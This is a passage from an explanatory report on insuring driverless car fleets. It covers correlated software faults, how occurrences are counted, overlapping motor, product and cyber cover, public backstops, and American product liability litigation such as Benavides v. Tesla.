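The price also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of a bad release were 0.4% instead of 2%, it would fall outside the one-in-200 standard, and the insurer would need capital for only about 30 claims. Insurers cannot tell from past claims which number is right, because even with a 2% yearly chance, a fleet has an 82% chance of going ten years without a bad release. Leo Grimm of Munich Re, a large reinsurer, says that underwriters of automated vehicles lack the loss history they would have for an ordinary trucking fleet, so they look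 instead at the equipment and how the operator uses it.

More driving provides less evidence that the software is reliable than one might expect from the number of miles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models an assessor who doubts that successive miles driven by the same software are independent tests. The doubt is reasonable because a million miles on the same dry streets mostly repeat one test.

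Pooling works across different developers. An insurer that covered 20 such fleets, each with its own software, would expect 440 claims, with a standard deviation of about 189, or 43% of the expected number, compared with 192% for one fleet. Andrew Robinson, who runs Apollo's parent company, Skyward, told William Blair that he expects roughly 20 operators on Uber's platform, which Apollo insures. But if one of them drove half the miles, the standard deviation would be about 98% of the expected number.

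Developers may also share parts. Erdoenmez (2019), writing for the insurer AXA XL in *Autonomous technologies an uncertain and evolving risk landscape*, warns that many carmakers rely on the same few suppliers, so one defective component can cause losses across the industry. An insurer that covers 20 brands may therefore have far fewer than 20 independent risks. S&P Global (2026) advises insurers to identify which companies supply the software in the cars they cover.

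### How many crashes one fault can cause

For a fault that appears only in certain situations, a simple model gives the expected number of crashes:

crashes = fleet miles per day × situations per mile × chance of a crash in each × days until the company stops it

Suppose the situation arises once every 100,000 miles, the faulty software causes a crash in 10% of cases, and the company takes 30 days to stop the crashes. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day covers 600,000 miles a day. Three million private cars that each drive 35 miles a day cover 105 million.

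| | Miles per day | Crashes per day | Crashes in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 robotaxis | 600,000 | 0.6 | 18 |
| 3 million private cars | 105 million | 105 | 3,150 |

The company does not know how often the situation arises, or how often it leads to a crash, until the fault appears. It could limit its mileage, but that would also limit its income. It has the most control over how many days the fault lasts. To keep the private cars to 18 crashes, their maker would have to stop the fault in about four hours.

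Those days include the time needed to notice the fault and the time needed to act. If a company needs n crashes before it sees a pattern, the model becomes:

crashes = n + (crashes per day × days needed to act)

If the maker takes one day to act after the fifth crash (n = 5), the robotaxis have about 5.6 crashes in total and the private cars have 110. The private cars reach their fifth crash in about an hour, compared with eight days for the robotaxis, but they then have far more crashes during the day their maker spends responding. Their maker must also learn about the crashes promptly, which is harder when it does not operate the cars.

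Reviewing near misses can speed this up. In this example, the robotaxis meet the dangerous situation six times a day and crash one time in ten. An operator that reviewed every such event would see five in about 20 hours, and would probably have had no more than one crash by then. An insurer therefore has good reason to make prompt review of near misses a condition of cover.

Private cars have a further delay if the maker cannot disable the faulty feature remotely. If half of the owners who still need the fix install it each week, the delay adds about 1,060 crashes, as many as leaving the whole fleet unrepaired for another ten days.

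### One occurrence or forty

Under a fleet's liability policy, the firm usually pays the first part of each loss, called the retention. The insurer pays the next part up to a limit, and the firm owes the rest. The retention and the limit often apply to each occurrence, an insurance term for one accident or event. A policy may also have an aggregate limit, which caps what the insurer pays for all occurrences in a year.

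A shared fault makes it hard to say what counts as one occurrence. Suppose a faulty release causes 40 crashes, and the policy has a $2 million retention and a $25 million limit above it, both per occurrence. If each crash costs $1.5 million and counts separately, every crash falls below the retention and the firm pays the full $60 million. If all 40 count as one occurrence, the firm pays the first $2 million, the insurer pays the next $25 million, and the firm pays the remaining $33 million.

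More expensive crashes reverse the two sides' interests:

| Cost per crash | Total cost | Insurer pays if there are 40 occurrences | Insurer pays if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $60 million | $0 | $25 million |
| $2.625 million | $105 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $5 million | $200 million | $120 million | $25 million |

If each crash costs $5 million, the firm wants the crashes counted as 40 occurrences and the insurer wants them counted as one. An annual aggregate limit of $50 million would cut the insurer's payment from $120 million to $50 million. Before a loss, neither side knows which way of counting will favour it, so agreeing on a definition should be easier then than afterwards.

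Ordinary motor policies generally treat crashes at different times and places as separate accidents. Makers' product liability policies often include a batch clause, which groups all claims from the same defect into one occurrence. The clause is easy to apply to a contaminated batch of medicine, but software has no obvious batch. The flooded-road fault in Waymo's cars may have lasted through four years of releases. If each release counted as a batch, a fault like this could involve a separate retention and limit for each release, whereas a single retention and limit would apply if the fault itself defined the batch. Some clauses also assign every claim to the policy year of the first one, so an insurer could owe money for crashes that happen after its policy has ended.

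The World Trade Center attack showed how much these definitions can matter. The leaseholder had about $3.5 billion of property cover per occurrence, and two planes hit the towers. After years of litigation, the attack counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, because the insurers had agreed to different wordings.

Reinsurance raises the same question. Many reinsurance contracts for storms treat all losses within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, as one event. The 4,000 robotaxis in the earlier example would have about two crashes in 72 hours and 18 in a month, so a clause written for storms would split the losses from one fault into many small events. In *Google joins line up of London robotaxi launches*, Sellers expects reinsurers to examine event definitions closely for the planned London services, and motor insurers to need explicit terms for software updates made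 during a policy year.

### When three policies cover the same crash

If a hacker makes a robotaxi run a red light and someone is hurt, the claim could fall under the operator's motor policy, the developer's product liability policy or a cyber policy. HUB International, an insurance broker, warns that a single incident can trigger all three. Payment may still be delayed, because each insurer may argue that another should pay first.

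It is also possible that neither policy would cover the claim. A cyber exclusion removes certain computer-related losses from a motor or liability policy. Some exclusions apply only to malicious attacks, but a broad one may apply to any computer failure, which in a driverless car could include almost every crash the software causes. Cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury, and many also exclude very damaging attacks by governments. The operator could therefore hold both policies and have no cover for Ben's wrist injury. Laws on compulsory motor insurance may prevent an insurer from using an exclusion against Ben, but they do not necessarily protect the operator's other cover.

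Moore sees problems with covering the whole risk under either a motor policy or a product liability policy. American motor policies pay for accidents, and an insurer could argue that a crash was not an accident because the software carried out its driving decisions intentionally. Swiss Re's *On the emerging risks of automation* also predicts disputes over intention, because liability policies exclude intentional acts. A court could well reject the insurer's argument, since the company that bought the policy did not intend the crash, but the dispute could still delay payment.

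Moore objects that product liability cover has a single aggregate limit. If the limit were $25 million for the year, the first few serious crashes could use it up and leave nothing for the rest. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Automated Vehicles and the Insurance Industry* (2018) estimated that a shift from personal motor insurance to product liability would double or triple the average premium, because cover would be broader and legal costs higher. Claim frequency would have to fall by almost 75% to keep the premium unchanged.

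Apollo's solution is a single policy that combines motor and product liability cover. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March that Apollo would use one master policy for Uber's driverless partners, covering developers, fleet operators and vehicle makers. This should help injured people, because the companies' insurers would have less to argue about. But it puts more of the loss from one fault on the same insurer.

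Separate policies can hide that concentration. A reinsurer might cover up to $10 million of losses for each of three insurers that sell motor, product and cyber policies to companies involved in the same fleet. If it treats these risks as unrelated, it may plan for a loss of $10 million but owe $30 million after a clash, the reinsurers' term for one event that leads to claims under several policies.

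Contracts between companies can also change how much an insurer ends up paying. If a carmaker has waived its right to claim against its software supplier, an insurer that pays for a crash may be unable to recover the money from that supplier. Erdoenmez says such a waiver materially affects AXA XL's underwriting and pricing.

### What reinsurers and actuaries say about accumulation

Accumulation is the total that an insurer could owe from one cause across all its policies. If a robotaxi policy has clear limits, the insurer knows the most it can lose on that contract. Accumulation is harder to manage with private cars, because an insurer that covers a tenth of the three million cars in the earlier example has 300,000 policies, each with its own limit, and no overall cap on what a single fault could cost.

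Allianz warned in a report on autonomous machines that one programming error, copied across many of them, could lead to an "unforeseen accumulation of losses". EPIC Insurance Brokers (2026) give a similar warning about a flawed update and add that ransomware on a central fleet platform could halt operations across several states in under an hour. Brokers benefit when customers worry about gaps in their cover, but here the insurers who would have to pay share their concern.

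Insurers already cover some correlated losses, such as those from hurricanes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why a failure at a company that supplies AI models to many businesses is harder to reinsure. A hurricane is an outside event that people can name, and its severity depends on measurable physical quantities such as wind speed. A software failure has no equivalent measure. Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom the paper cites, thinks insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price a failure that affects many customers at once. The same reasoning applies to a driving system that several carmakers buy.

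*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges accumulation risk from business AI to be low at present, or manageable through exclusions, but expects it to grow quickly. The risk is already further developed in driverless fleets than in many business uses of AI, because thousands of cars run the same software release. Exclusions are a poor solution for cars because they protect the insurer by leaving someone else with the loss.

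Actuaries have methods for this, but they depend on judgement. The Casualty Actuarial Society recommends scenario analysis and simulation. Otuteye and colleagues propose simulating a fleet's year many times. Each run randomly draws the number of collisions, the fleet's share of blame and the cost of each injury, then adds up the losses. The results can help a company decide how much risk to keep and what to pay for aggregate stop-loss cover, which limits its total yearly loss.

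An actuary could include shared faults by first simulating whether a bad release occurs that year and, if one does, raising the collision rate for every car. This takes little extra computing, but choosing the fault's probability and size is hard. Engineers' knowledge may be more useful for that than claims records.

Even without a shared fault, losses could become more uneven. *Connected and autonomous vehicle injury loss events* (Shannon, Jannusch and colleagues, 2021) explores scenarios in which automation prevents many minor injuries but fewer of the expensive ones. In Ireland, about 5% of injury claims cost more than €100,000. In the scenarios, that share rises to between 10% and 40%, which creates a second peak in the distribution of claim costs.

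| Reduction in collisions causing injury | Total injury claim cost, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 20% | 110% |
| 40% | 111% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 80% | 60% |

These scenarios use assumed costs, and actual claims from driverless fleets may differ. But the scenarios show how insurers could pay more in total even if there are fewer injuries. A shared fault would cost insurers even more if each crash it caused were also more likely to lead to an expensive claim.

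### Whether a quick shutdown is enough

An operator can argue that it can limit an insurer's losses in a way no human fleet can, by taking every car off the road once it finds a fault. The crash model supports this argument for faults that appear gradually. If the robotaxi operator in the example stopped its cars after one day instead of 30, it would expect less than one crash instead of 18. Even a very common fault would then cause a loss that many insurers could afford.

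But an operator has to recognise the fault first, and Waymo has sometimes taken weeks to do that. An insurer could reward speed by charging lower premiums to companies that report unusual events within hours and have practised a shutdown. It could also require them to release updates in stages.

Neither measure helps much if the fault acts everywhere at once. A mistake in how software handles a certain date, for example, could affect every moving car in the same minute. The length of the response then hardly matters, and the model becomes:

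crashes = cars moving at that moment × chance that each one crashes

If half of 4,000 robotaxis are moving and 10% of those crash, there are 200 crashes. If 5% of three million private cars are moving, which is about average for cars that drive 35 miles a day, the same crash rate would cause 15,000 crashes. At $50,000 each, they would cost $750 million. If many serious injuries raised the average to $1.5 million, the total would be $22.5 billion. Most faults would not make 10% of moving cars crash, but an attacker might look for one that did.

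Some security weaknesses affect several makes of car. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Autonomous Vehicles and Cyber Risk* (2022) describes researchers who used a drone to take over a Tesla's infotainment system without any action by the owner. They could not control the driving, and Tesla fixed the weakness, but other carmakers widely used the same component. In a separate test in 2019, researchers sent false satellite positioning signals to a Tesla using a driver assistance feature. The car slowed suddenly and veered off the main road.

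These were demonstrations on single cars. Swiss Re noted in its undated article that no large-scale cyberattack on connected vehicles had yet occurred. But past frequency is a weaker guide to attacks than to ordinary crashes, because an attacker chooses when to act and may wait until more cars share the same software.

The ability to shut down a fleet can create a risk. An attacker who gained access to the stop command could stop thousands of cars in the road, and one who blocked it could prevent the operator from ending an attack. An operator could reduce this danger by dividing its fleet into groups with separate access credentials, so that no single stolen credential would give access to every car. This would not remove a fault in the software the cars share.

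A quick shutdown makes many ordinary faults insurable, particularly in fleets that one company operates. For hacking and simultaneous failures, insurers will probably offer cover only up to a limit. Someone else must bear the losses above that limit, and the developer may not have enough money to pay for them.

### Public backstops

In *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 RAND Corporation report, Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues concluded that American liability law could probably handle small and medium-sized cyberattacks. They thought a very large attack could cause losses greater than insurers and reinsurers can pay, leading to bankruptcies and leaving victims without compensation. They suggested that policymakers consider a public backstop, in which the government pays part of the largest losses.

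Channon and Marson's *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* focuses on mass hacking in Britain, because an attack is likely to affect every vehicle running the same software version. They think this risk may be too uncertain for insurers to accept without a large rise in premiums, which would slow adoption.

They propose different funds for smaller and larger losses. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance and which already compensates victims of uninsured drivers, would pay for less expensive hacks. A reinsurance pool with government support would help pay for the most expensive ones. Which fund applies would depend on the cost of the hack, not the number of vehicles, because one hacked car could do more damage than a fleet whose brakes came on.

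Governments already support insurance for several other risks:

| Scheme | Who pays at first | Who pays for larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| American terrorism programme | Private insurers, up to a deductible | The federal government pays most of the rest, up to a cap |
| Pool Re, for terrorism in Britain | Private insurers, then their shared pool | The government lends the pool money |
| Flood Re, for British homes | Private insurers, which can pass flood risk to the scheme | A fund financed by premiums and a levy on insurers |
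| American nuclear accidents | The reactor operator's insurers | All reactor operators contribute; Congress decides about anything more |

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks had disrupted the insurance market. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* explains that the government reimburses insurers for part of what they pay in terrorism claims, charges them no premium and requires them to offer commercial terrorism cover. An insurer's deductible is 20% of its premiums in the lines of business the programme covers, and the government pays 80% of losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the other $400 million.

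This programme would be of limited use after an attack on robotaxis. It has excluded commercial motor insurance since 2005, although it can apply to general liability policies. The Treasury must also certify the attack as terrorism, so an ordinary software fault would not qualify.

Pool Re covers commercial property damage and lost business income, and later added damage from cyberterrorism. Channon and Marson point out that it does not cover personal injury, and that covering it would make a similar pool for cars more expensive. If Pool Re runs out of money, the government lends it money, which the pool repays. Unlike American insurers, British insurers also pay for this guarantee through the pool.

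American nuclear operators must share the cost of the largest accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large nuclear site carries about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar system for driverless cars would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety. But the United States has more than 90 power reactors and very few large robotaxi operators, so the company that caused a disaster might also have to provide most of the shared fund.

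If taxpayers covered the worst losses from ordinary software faults without charge, developers could have less incentive to spend money on testing their releases. The case for public support is stronger for attacks by terrorists or governments, which a developer can make harder but cannot entirely prevent. Channon and Marson acknowledge the criticism that the car industry creates the risk of hacking, but reply that housebuilders also add to the flood risk that Flood Re helps to cover. They think insurers in a pool would still have an incentive to promote safety, because they would pay part of each loss and try to recover it from the manufacturer.

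Public support could also be temporary, lasting only until insurers have enough data to price the risk themselves. Flood Re is due to close after 25 years. The American terrorism insurance programme was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress has repeatedly extended it. In December 2026 the House of Representatives sent another extension to the President (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

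## Fault and product liability in American courts

When a faulty software release injures 40 people, the cost to insurers depends on how many of them can prove a claim, and against whom. The United States has no federal liability rule for driverless cars. State law governs these claims, and judges mostly apply rules they developed for careless drivers and dangerous products.

### Three routes to compensation

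Ben, whose wrist broke when a driverless taxi ran a red light, could start with a negligence claim. If a human employee had been driving, the taxi company would automatically be liable for the employee's mistake. Because software is not an employee, a court might require Ben to show that people at the company were careless, for example by keeping the cars on the road after learning that the cars misread traffic signals.

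An early case pointed to a simpler approach. In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors over a collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors disputed the blame but accepted that the car had to use reasonable care. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether the car had that duty.

Ben could also claim that the product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly soldered sensor. A design defect is part of the intended design and so is present in every copy built to it. Most software faults are of this kind. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they would not otherwise recognise. Ben was not a user, but Florida, for example, lets bystanders sue over a maker's failure to give someone else a warning it should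 have given.

Some state laws define who counts as the driver. Florida treats an automated driving system as the operator while it is on, and a 2017 Texas law gave that role to the system's owner. Both rules concern compliance with traffic law. They help an injured person because running a red light is strong evidence of negligence, but they do not determine who pays the medical bills, and the software Florida treats as the operator has no money to pay them. Michigan goes further for certain fleets by making the carmaker assume liability when its system is at fault.

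### Why proof costs more

To show that Anna was negligent, Ben needed a police report and perhaps a witness. A design defect claim usually needs engineers and can involve a lot of work. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal Autopilot crash, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida needed 98 pages just to decide which evidence and claims could go to a jury (*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025).

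The victims' side hired a crash reconstruction engineer, who analysed the car's logs, and a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Tesla's expert tested 2019 models from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo, sometimes with a robot at the wheel, and obtained black 2010 Chevrolet Tahoes to match the vehicle in the crash. The judge allowed the night-time tests but excluded the daytime ones, in which cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph. Those tests had little relevance to hitting the side of a parked vehicle in the dark at about 60 mph.

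If experts and testing cost a hypothetical $300,000 per case and a lawyer expects to win half of such cases, the winning cases must bring in an average of $600,000 just to cover that expense. Ben's losses are $20,000, so a negligence claim that he can prove with a video of the junction is worth much more to him than a defect claim that requires an inquiry into the software, even though strict liability sounds more generous than negligence.

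The manufacturer also holds most of the evidence. Tesla denied having some of the crash data that the plaintiffs in *Benavides* wanted, but an outside expert retrieved it. A victim with a smaller claim could not have paid for that work. In October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla for deliberate violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

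### When is software defective?

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

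Florida recognises both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test for design defects. Many other states require plaintiffs to show an alternative design in most cases. California lets juries use consumer expectations when ordinary experience is enough to judge the failure. In other California cases, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

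Ben would do well under the consumer test, since everyone expects a taxi to stop at a red light. Ordinary people's expectations are less clear when a sensor picks up a faint shape in fog. Advertising can raise expectations, so a company that promises superhuman driving may face a stricter test.

The risk-utility test asks whether a change would have been worth making:

harm avoided > new harm caused + cost of the change

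Suppose a carmaker could make emergency braking respond to objects outside the car's lane. The change would prevent 40 crashes costing $200,000 each, or $8 million in all. But it would also make cars brake for things that are not there, causing 25 rear-end crashes at $20,000 each, or $0.5 million. If the engineering costs $3 million, the change costs $3.5 million in total and is clearly worthwhile. If false braking causes 400 rear-end crashes, the total rises to $11 million, which is more than the change saves. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about the crashes that the alternative design might cause, as well as the crash it would have prevented.

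### Can a later release prove the case?

The federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. This limits plaintiffs who want to present a later software fix as an alternative design, even though such a fix seems ideal because it runs on the same car with the same sensors and costs almost nothing to copy. Plaintiffs can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the company denies it. California's courts do not apply their state's version of this rule to strict liability claims.

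The date of a crash therefore affects whether a fix can be used as evidence of a defect. Waymo's school bus fix reached its cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025. If a car still waiting for the update had hit a child on November 10, the family could have pointed out that other cars already had the fix. If the crash had happened on November 1, the federal rule would generally have barred the family from using the fix to prove a defect.

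An earlier release can be even better evidence. Waymo traced the school bus fault to its August 2025 software, so a plaintiff could argue that the previous version was a safer design the company had already used. Waymo could reply that the older software was worse at predicting other road users' movements, and the jury would again have to weigh one risk against another.

A later fix also doesn't prove that engineers could have written it sooner. Florida juries must consider what was technically possible when the product was made. That date is clear for a car's brakes, but for software it could be the day the car left the factory or the day the company released that version. The release date makes more sense, because the company decides again what the car will run with each update.

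### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a dark two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

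Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla for design and warning defects. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct rather than compensate the victim.

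Florida makes each party pay only its own share of compensation, so Tesla does not owe McGee's $86 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Florida also generally forbids companies to insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, so Tesla would have to pay most of this verdict itself even with ample liability cover.

Tesla's best argument for overturning the verdict is that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator (Tesla, 2025). Emergency braking at the time was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. The Model S had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but Tesla said this happened in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car. Tesla also pointed out that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and that only one, a Cadillac, restricted it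 to approved roads.

The victims' best argument is that Tesla did too little to keep McGee attentive. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattention, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. It checked whether his hands were on the wheel, not whether he was looking at the road. The car also let him use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, on a county road, although the owner's manual said it was only for highways and limited-access roads. In 2017, before Tesla built his car, federal crash investigators had recommended better monitoring and limits on where such systems could operate. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

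Tesla replied that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and the victims' experts conceded this. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that the victims needed only evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash, because a crash can have more than one legal cause.

The accelerator argument is much stronger against the claim about braking than against the claim about attention. It could still undo the whole verdict, because Tesla says it deserves a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked enough evidence.

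### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance, so the verdict discourages useful safety technology. This is a serious objection, but the victims' side faulted Tesla for letting a driver who repeatedly misused the assistance carry on after a brief stop, not simply for offering it.

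The American Property Casualty Insurance Association also signed the brief. Its members write nearly 63% of American property and casualty insurance. Some insure manufacturers, who want less product liability, but others insure drivers and would benefit if they could recover their payments from carmakers.

The dispute over punitive damages could change the total far more than the dispute over compensation. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The trial court calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would allow $387 million. Tesla's side would calculate it from Tesla's $42.57 million share. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of that share.

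| Possible outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Tesla's lower valuation of the losses, no punitive damages | about $23 million | $0 | about $23 million |
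| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla has a helpful precedent. In 2025 a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages over the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Model 3 crashed in 2019, EVMagz reported. The Chamber's brief emphasises the court's findings that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla repeatedly warned drivers. Federal judges normally follow state appeals courts on questions of state law, so the victims need to show that their evidence of misconduct was stronger than the evidence in Banner's case. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury blamed McGee more than Tesla. That comparison matters less, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved.

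*Benavides* is only a partial guide to driverless claims, because a human, McGee, was driving with Autopilot's assistance. Had the car been driverless, Tesla could not have argued that a driver was pressing the accelerator. If nobody else shared the blame, it would have owed the full $129 million in compensation. But the victims would have lost their best theory, that Autopilot made the driver complacent, and would have had to show that the software itself drove badly.

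### What one verdict means for every other car

If a jury finds that a software release misreads towed vehicles, issue preclusion sometimes allows the next person hit by a car running that release to treat the question as settled. A party that has fully contested an issue and lost cannot reopen it in a later case if the issue is the same, the first court decided it in a final judgment, and that judgment depended on it.

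The US Supreme Court ruled in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) that a new plaintiff may sometimes hold a defendant to a finding from a case it lost to somebody else. Judges should refuse if the plaintiff could easily have joined the first case, if the defendant had little reason to fight it hard, or if the defendant has won similar cases. Florida is stricter and generally requires the same parties in both cases. A federal judgment on a state-law claim usually has the same effect as a judgment from that state's own courts. Florida's rule would therefore probably prevent other crash victims from relying on *Benavides* as proof that Autopilot is defective, even if Tesla loses its appeal.

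Software meets the identical-issue requirement unusually well because every copy of a release is the same. But a later plaintiff must still prove that the same fault caused their own crash, and prove their losses. A finding about one release may not apply to the next if the relevant code has changed. A vague verdict is also of little use, because if a jury considers three alleged defects and says only that the design was defective, a later court may not know which of them the jury found.

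A company that loses a trial may be bound by the result in later cases, but it cannot use a win to bind injured people who took no part in the case. If it has a 20% chance of losing each of ten independent trials, it has an 89% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It therefore has a good reason to settle the strongest claim against it early.

For an insurer, one court finding can raise the expected cost of every similar claim. If 40 crashes cost $1.5 million each and each victim has a 30% chance of winning, the insurer's expected bill is $18 million. If the first verdict then raises the remaining victims' chances to 80%, the expected bill for the other 39 claims is almost $47 million. Fixing the software would not reduce this cost, because the crashes would already have happened.

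A verdict can influence later cases even when it is not binding. Lawyers can reuse experts, testimony and internal documents, which lowers the cost of the next claim. Judges may also allow evidence of other crashes if they are similar enough to the one at issue. The *Benavides* judge allowed evidence of other Autopilot crashes despite Tesla's objection, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Crashes involving the same software release should be easier to compare than crashes involving different drivers and different software.

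A recall notice may also help a plaintiff, though courts differ on whether juries can see one. Waymo reported in its notices that every recalled car had the defect, which would make it easier for a plaintiff to show that the car that hit them had it.

Settlements prevent most of these effects. Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A class action, which decides many people's claims together, could have a broader effect but is hard to sustain. In October the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, undid one that accused Tesla of misleading buyers about self-driving, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports.

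### Claims against cars with no driver

The pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged in San Francisco in 2023 also settled. Press reports in May 2024 put the amount at between $8 million and $12 million. A human driver had hit her first and fled, so the outcome of a trial might have depended on how much harm each vehicle caused. A jury would have needed little engineering knowledge to judge the dragging, because a careful driver who has just hit someone checks where that person is before moving the car.

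A San Francisco cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo in June 2025. According to her complaint, a passenger opened the door of a stopped Waymo into her path, throwing her into a second Waymo. The passenger would be an obvious target for a negligence claim, but Hanki also blames where the cars stopped and a warning system meant to alert passengers to approaching cyclists. The case shows that a company can face claims over its driverless cars even when a person made the last mistake.

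### Should courts judge the fleet or the crash?

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues for judging a design mainly by the safety of the whole fleet, because one system drives every car. A maker would meet its duty if testing before sale showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones, and if it told buyers about the remaining risk. It could disclose that risk through the insurance premium, which reduces a complicated crash record to a price that buyers can compare. The maker would remain strictly liable if the system malfunctioned or a hacker took it over.

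In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, propose that a "computer driver" should owe the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be responsible for a crash if the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a person. Victims could still bring product liability claims, but they would not have to prove a design defect to be paid for harm caused by ordinary bad driving.

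The proposals differ most for a car that is safer on average but sometimes fails where a careful human would not. Suppose careless human drivers would cause 200 injury crashes over a certain distance, and the software causes 50, of which a careful person would have avoided 30. Each crash costs $50,000.

Under Geistfeld's proposal, the software passes, since 50 is less than half of 200. The maker would owe nothing for the design if testing had shown this and it had disclosed the risk. The 30 victims would have to argue that the system malfunctioned, which would be difficult if it ran as its engineers had written it and still misjudged the situation, like the Waymo cars that hit a towed pickup truck in Phoenix. The buyer also learns of the risk from the premium, but Ben, who is crossing the junction, never sees it.

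Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, the maker pays the 30 victims $1.5 million. The software's good average safety record is no defence, just as years of safe driving would not excuse Anna for running a red light. Safer cars can still be economic under this rule, because the maker pays 85% less than the $10 million that careless human drivers would have paid for their 200 crashes.

Widen and Koopman's rule is better for compensating people like Ben, and it keeps most claims cheap to prove. It helps less when software could outperform a person. If a car's sensors detect a cyclist that no human could see in the dark, and the software fails to respond, a standard based on human drivers might excuse the failure. A product claim could cover that case, and Geistfeld's fleet data would help a jury decide whether the design was reasonable.

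Geistfeld's rule would lower insurers' costs in ordinary years but could concentrate them in bad ones. If a court concluded that poor testing had hidden the fleet's true record of 101 crashes rather than 99, the maker would lose its protection at the 100-crash threshold and could owe damages for all 101 at once. Widen and Koopman's rule has no such threshold, but a fault that causes 40 careless crashes would still produce 40 claims.

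### What legislators might change

Florida considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It would have allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March 2026, Electrek reported.

The main bill in Congress for self-driving cars is the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough for where it will drive. In return, states could not prohibit vehicles with a compliant safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law.

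Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that a House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, with Democrats opposing its limits on states. Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against that draft but still expected a bipartisan law, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The bill then needed approval from the full committee and both houses of Congress.

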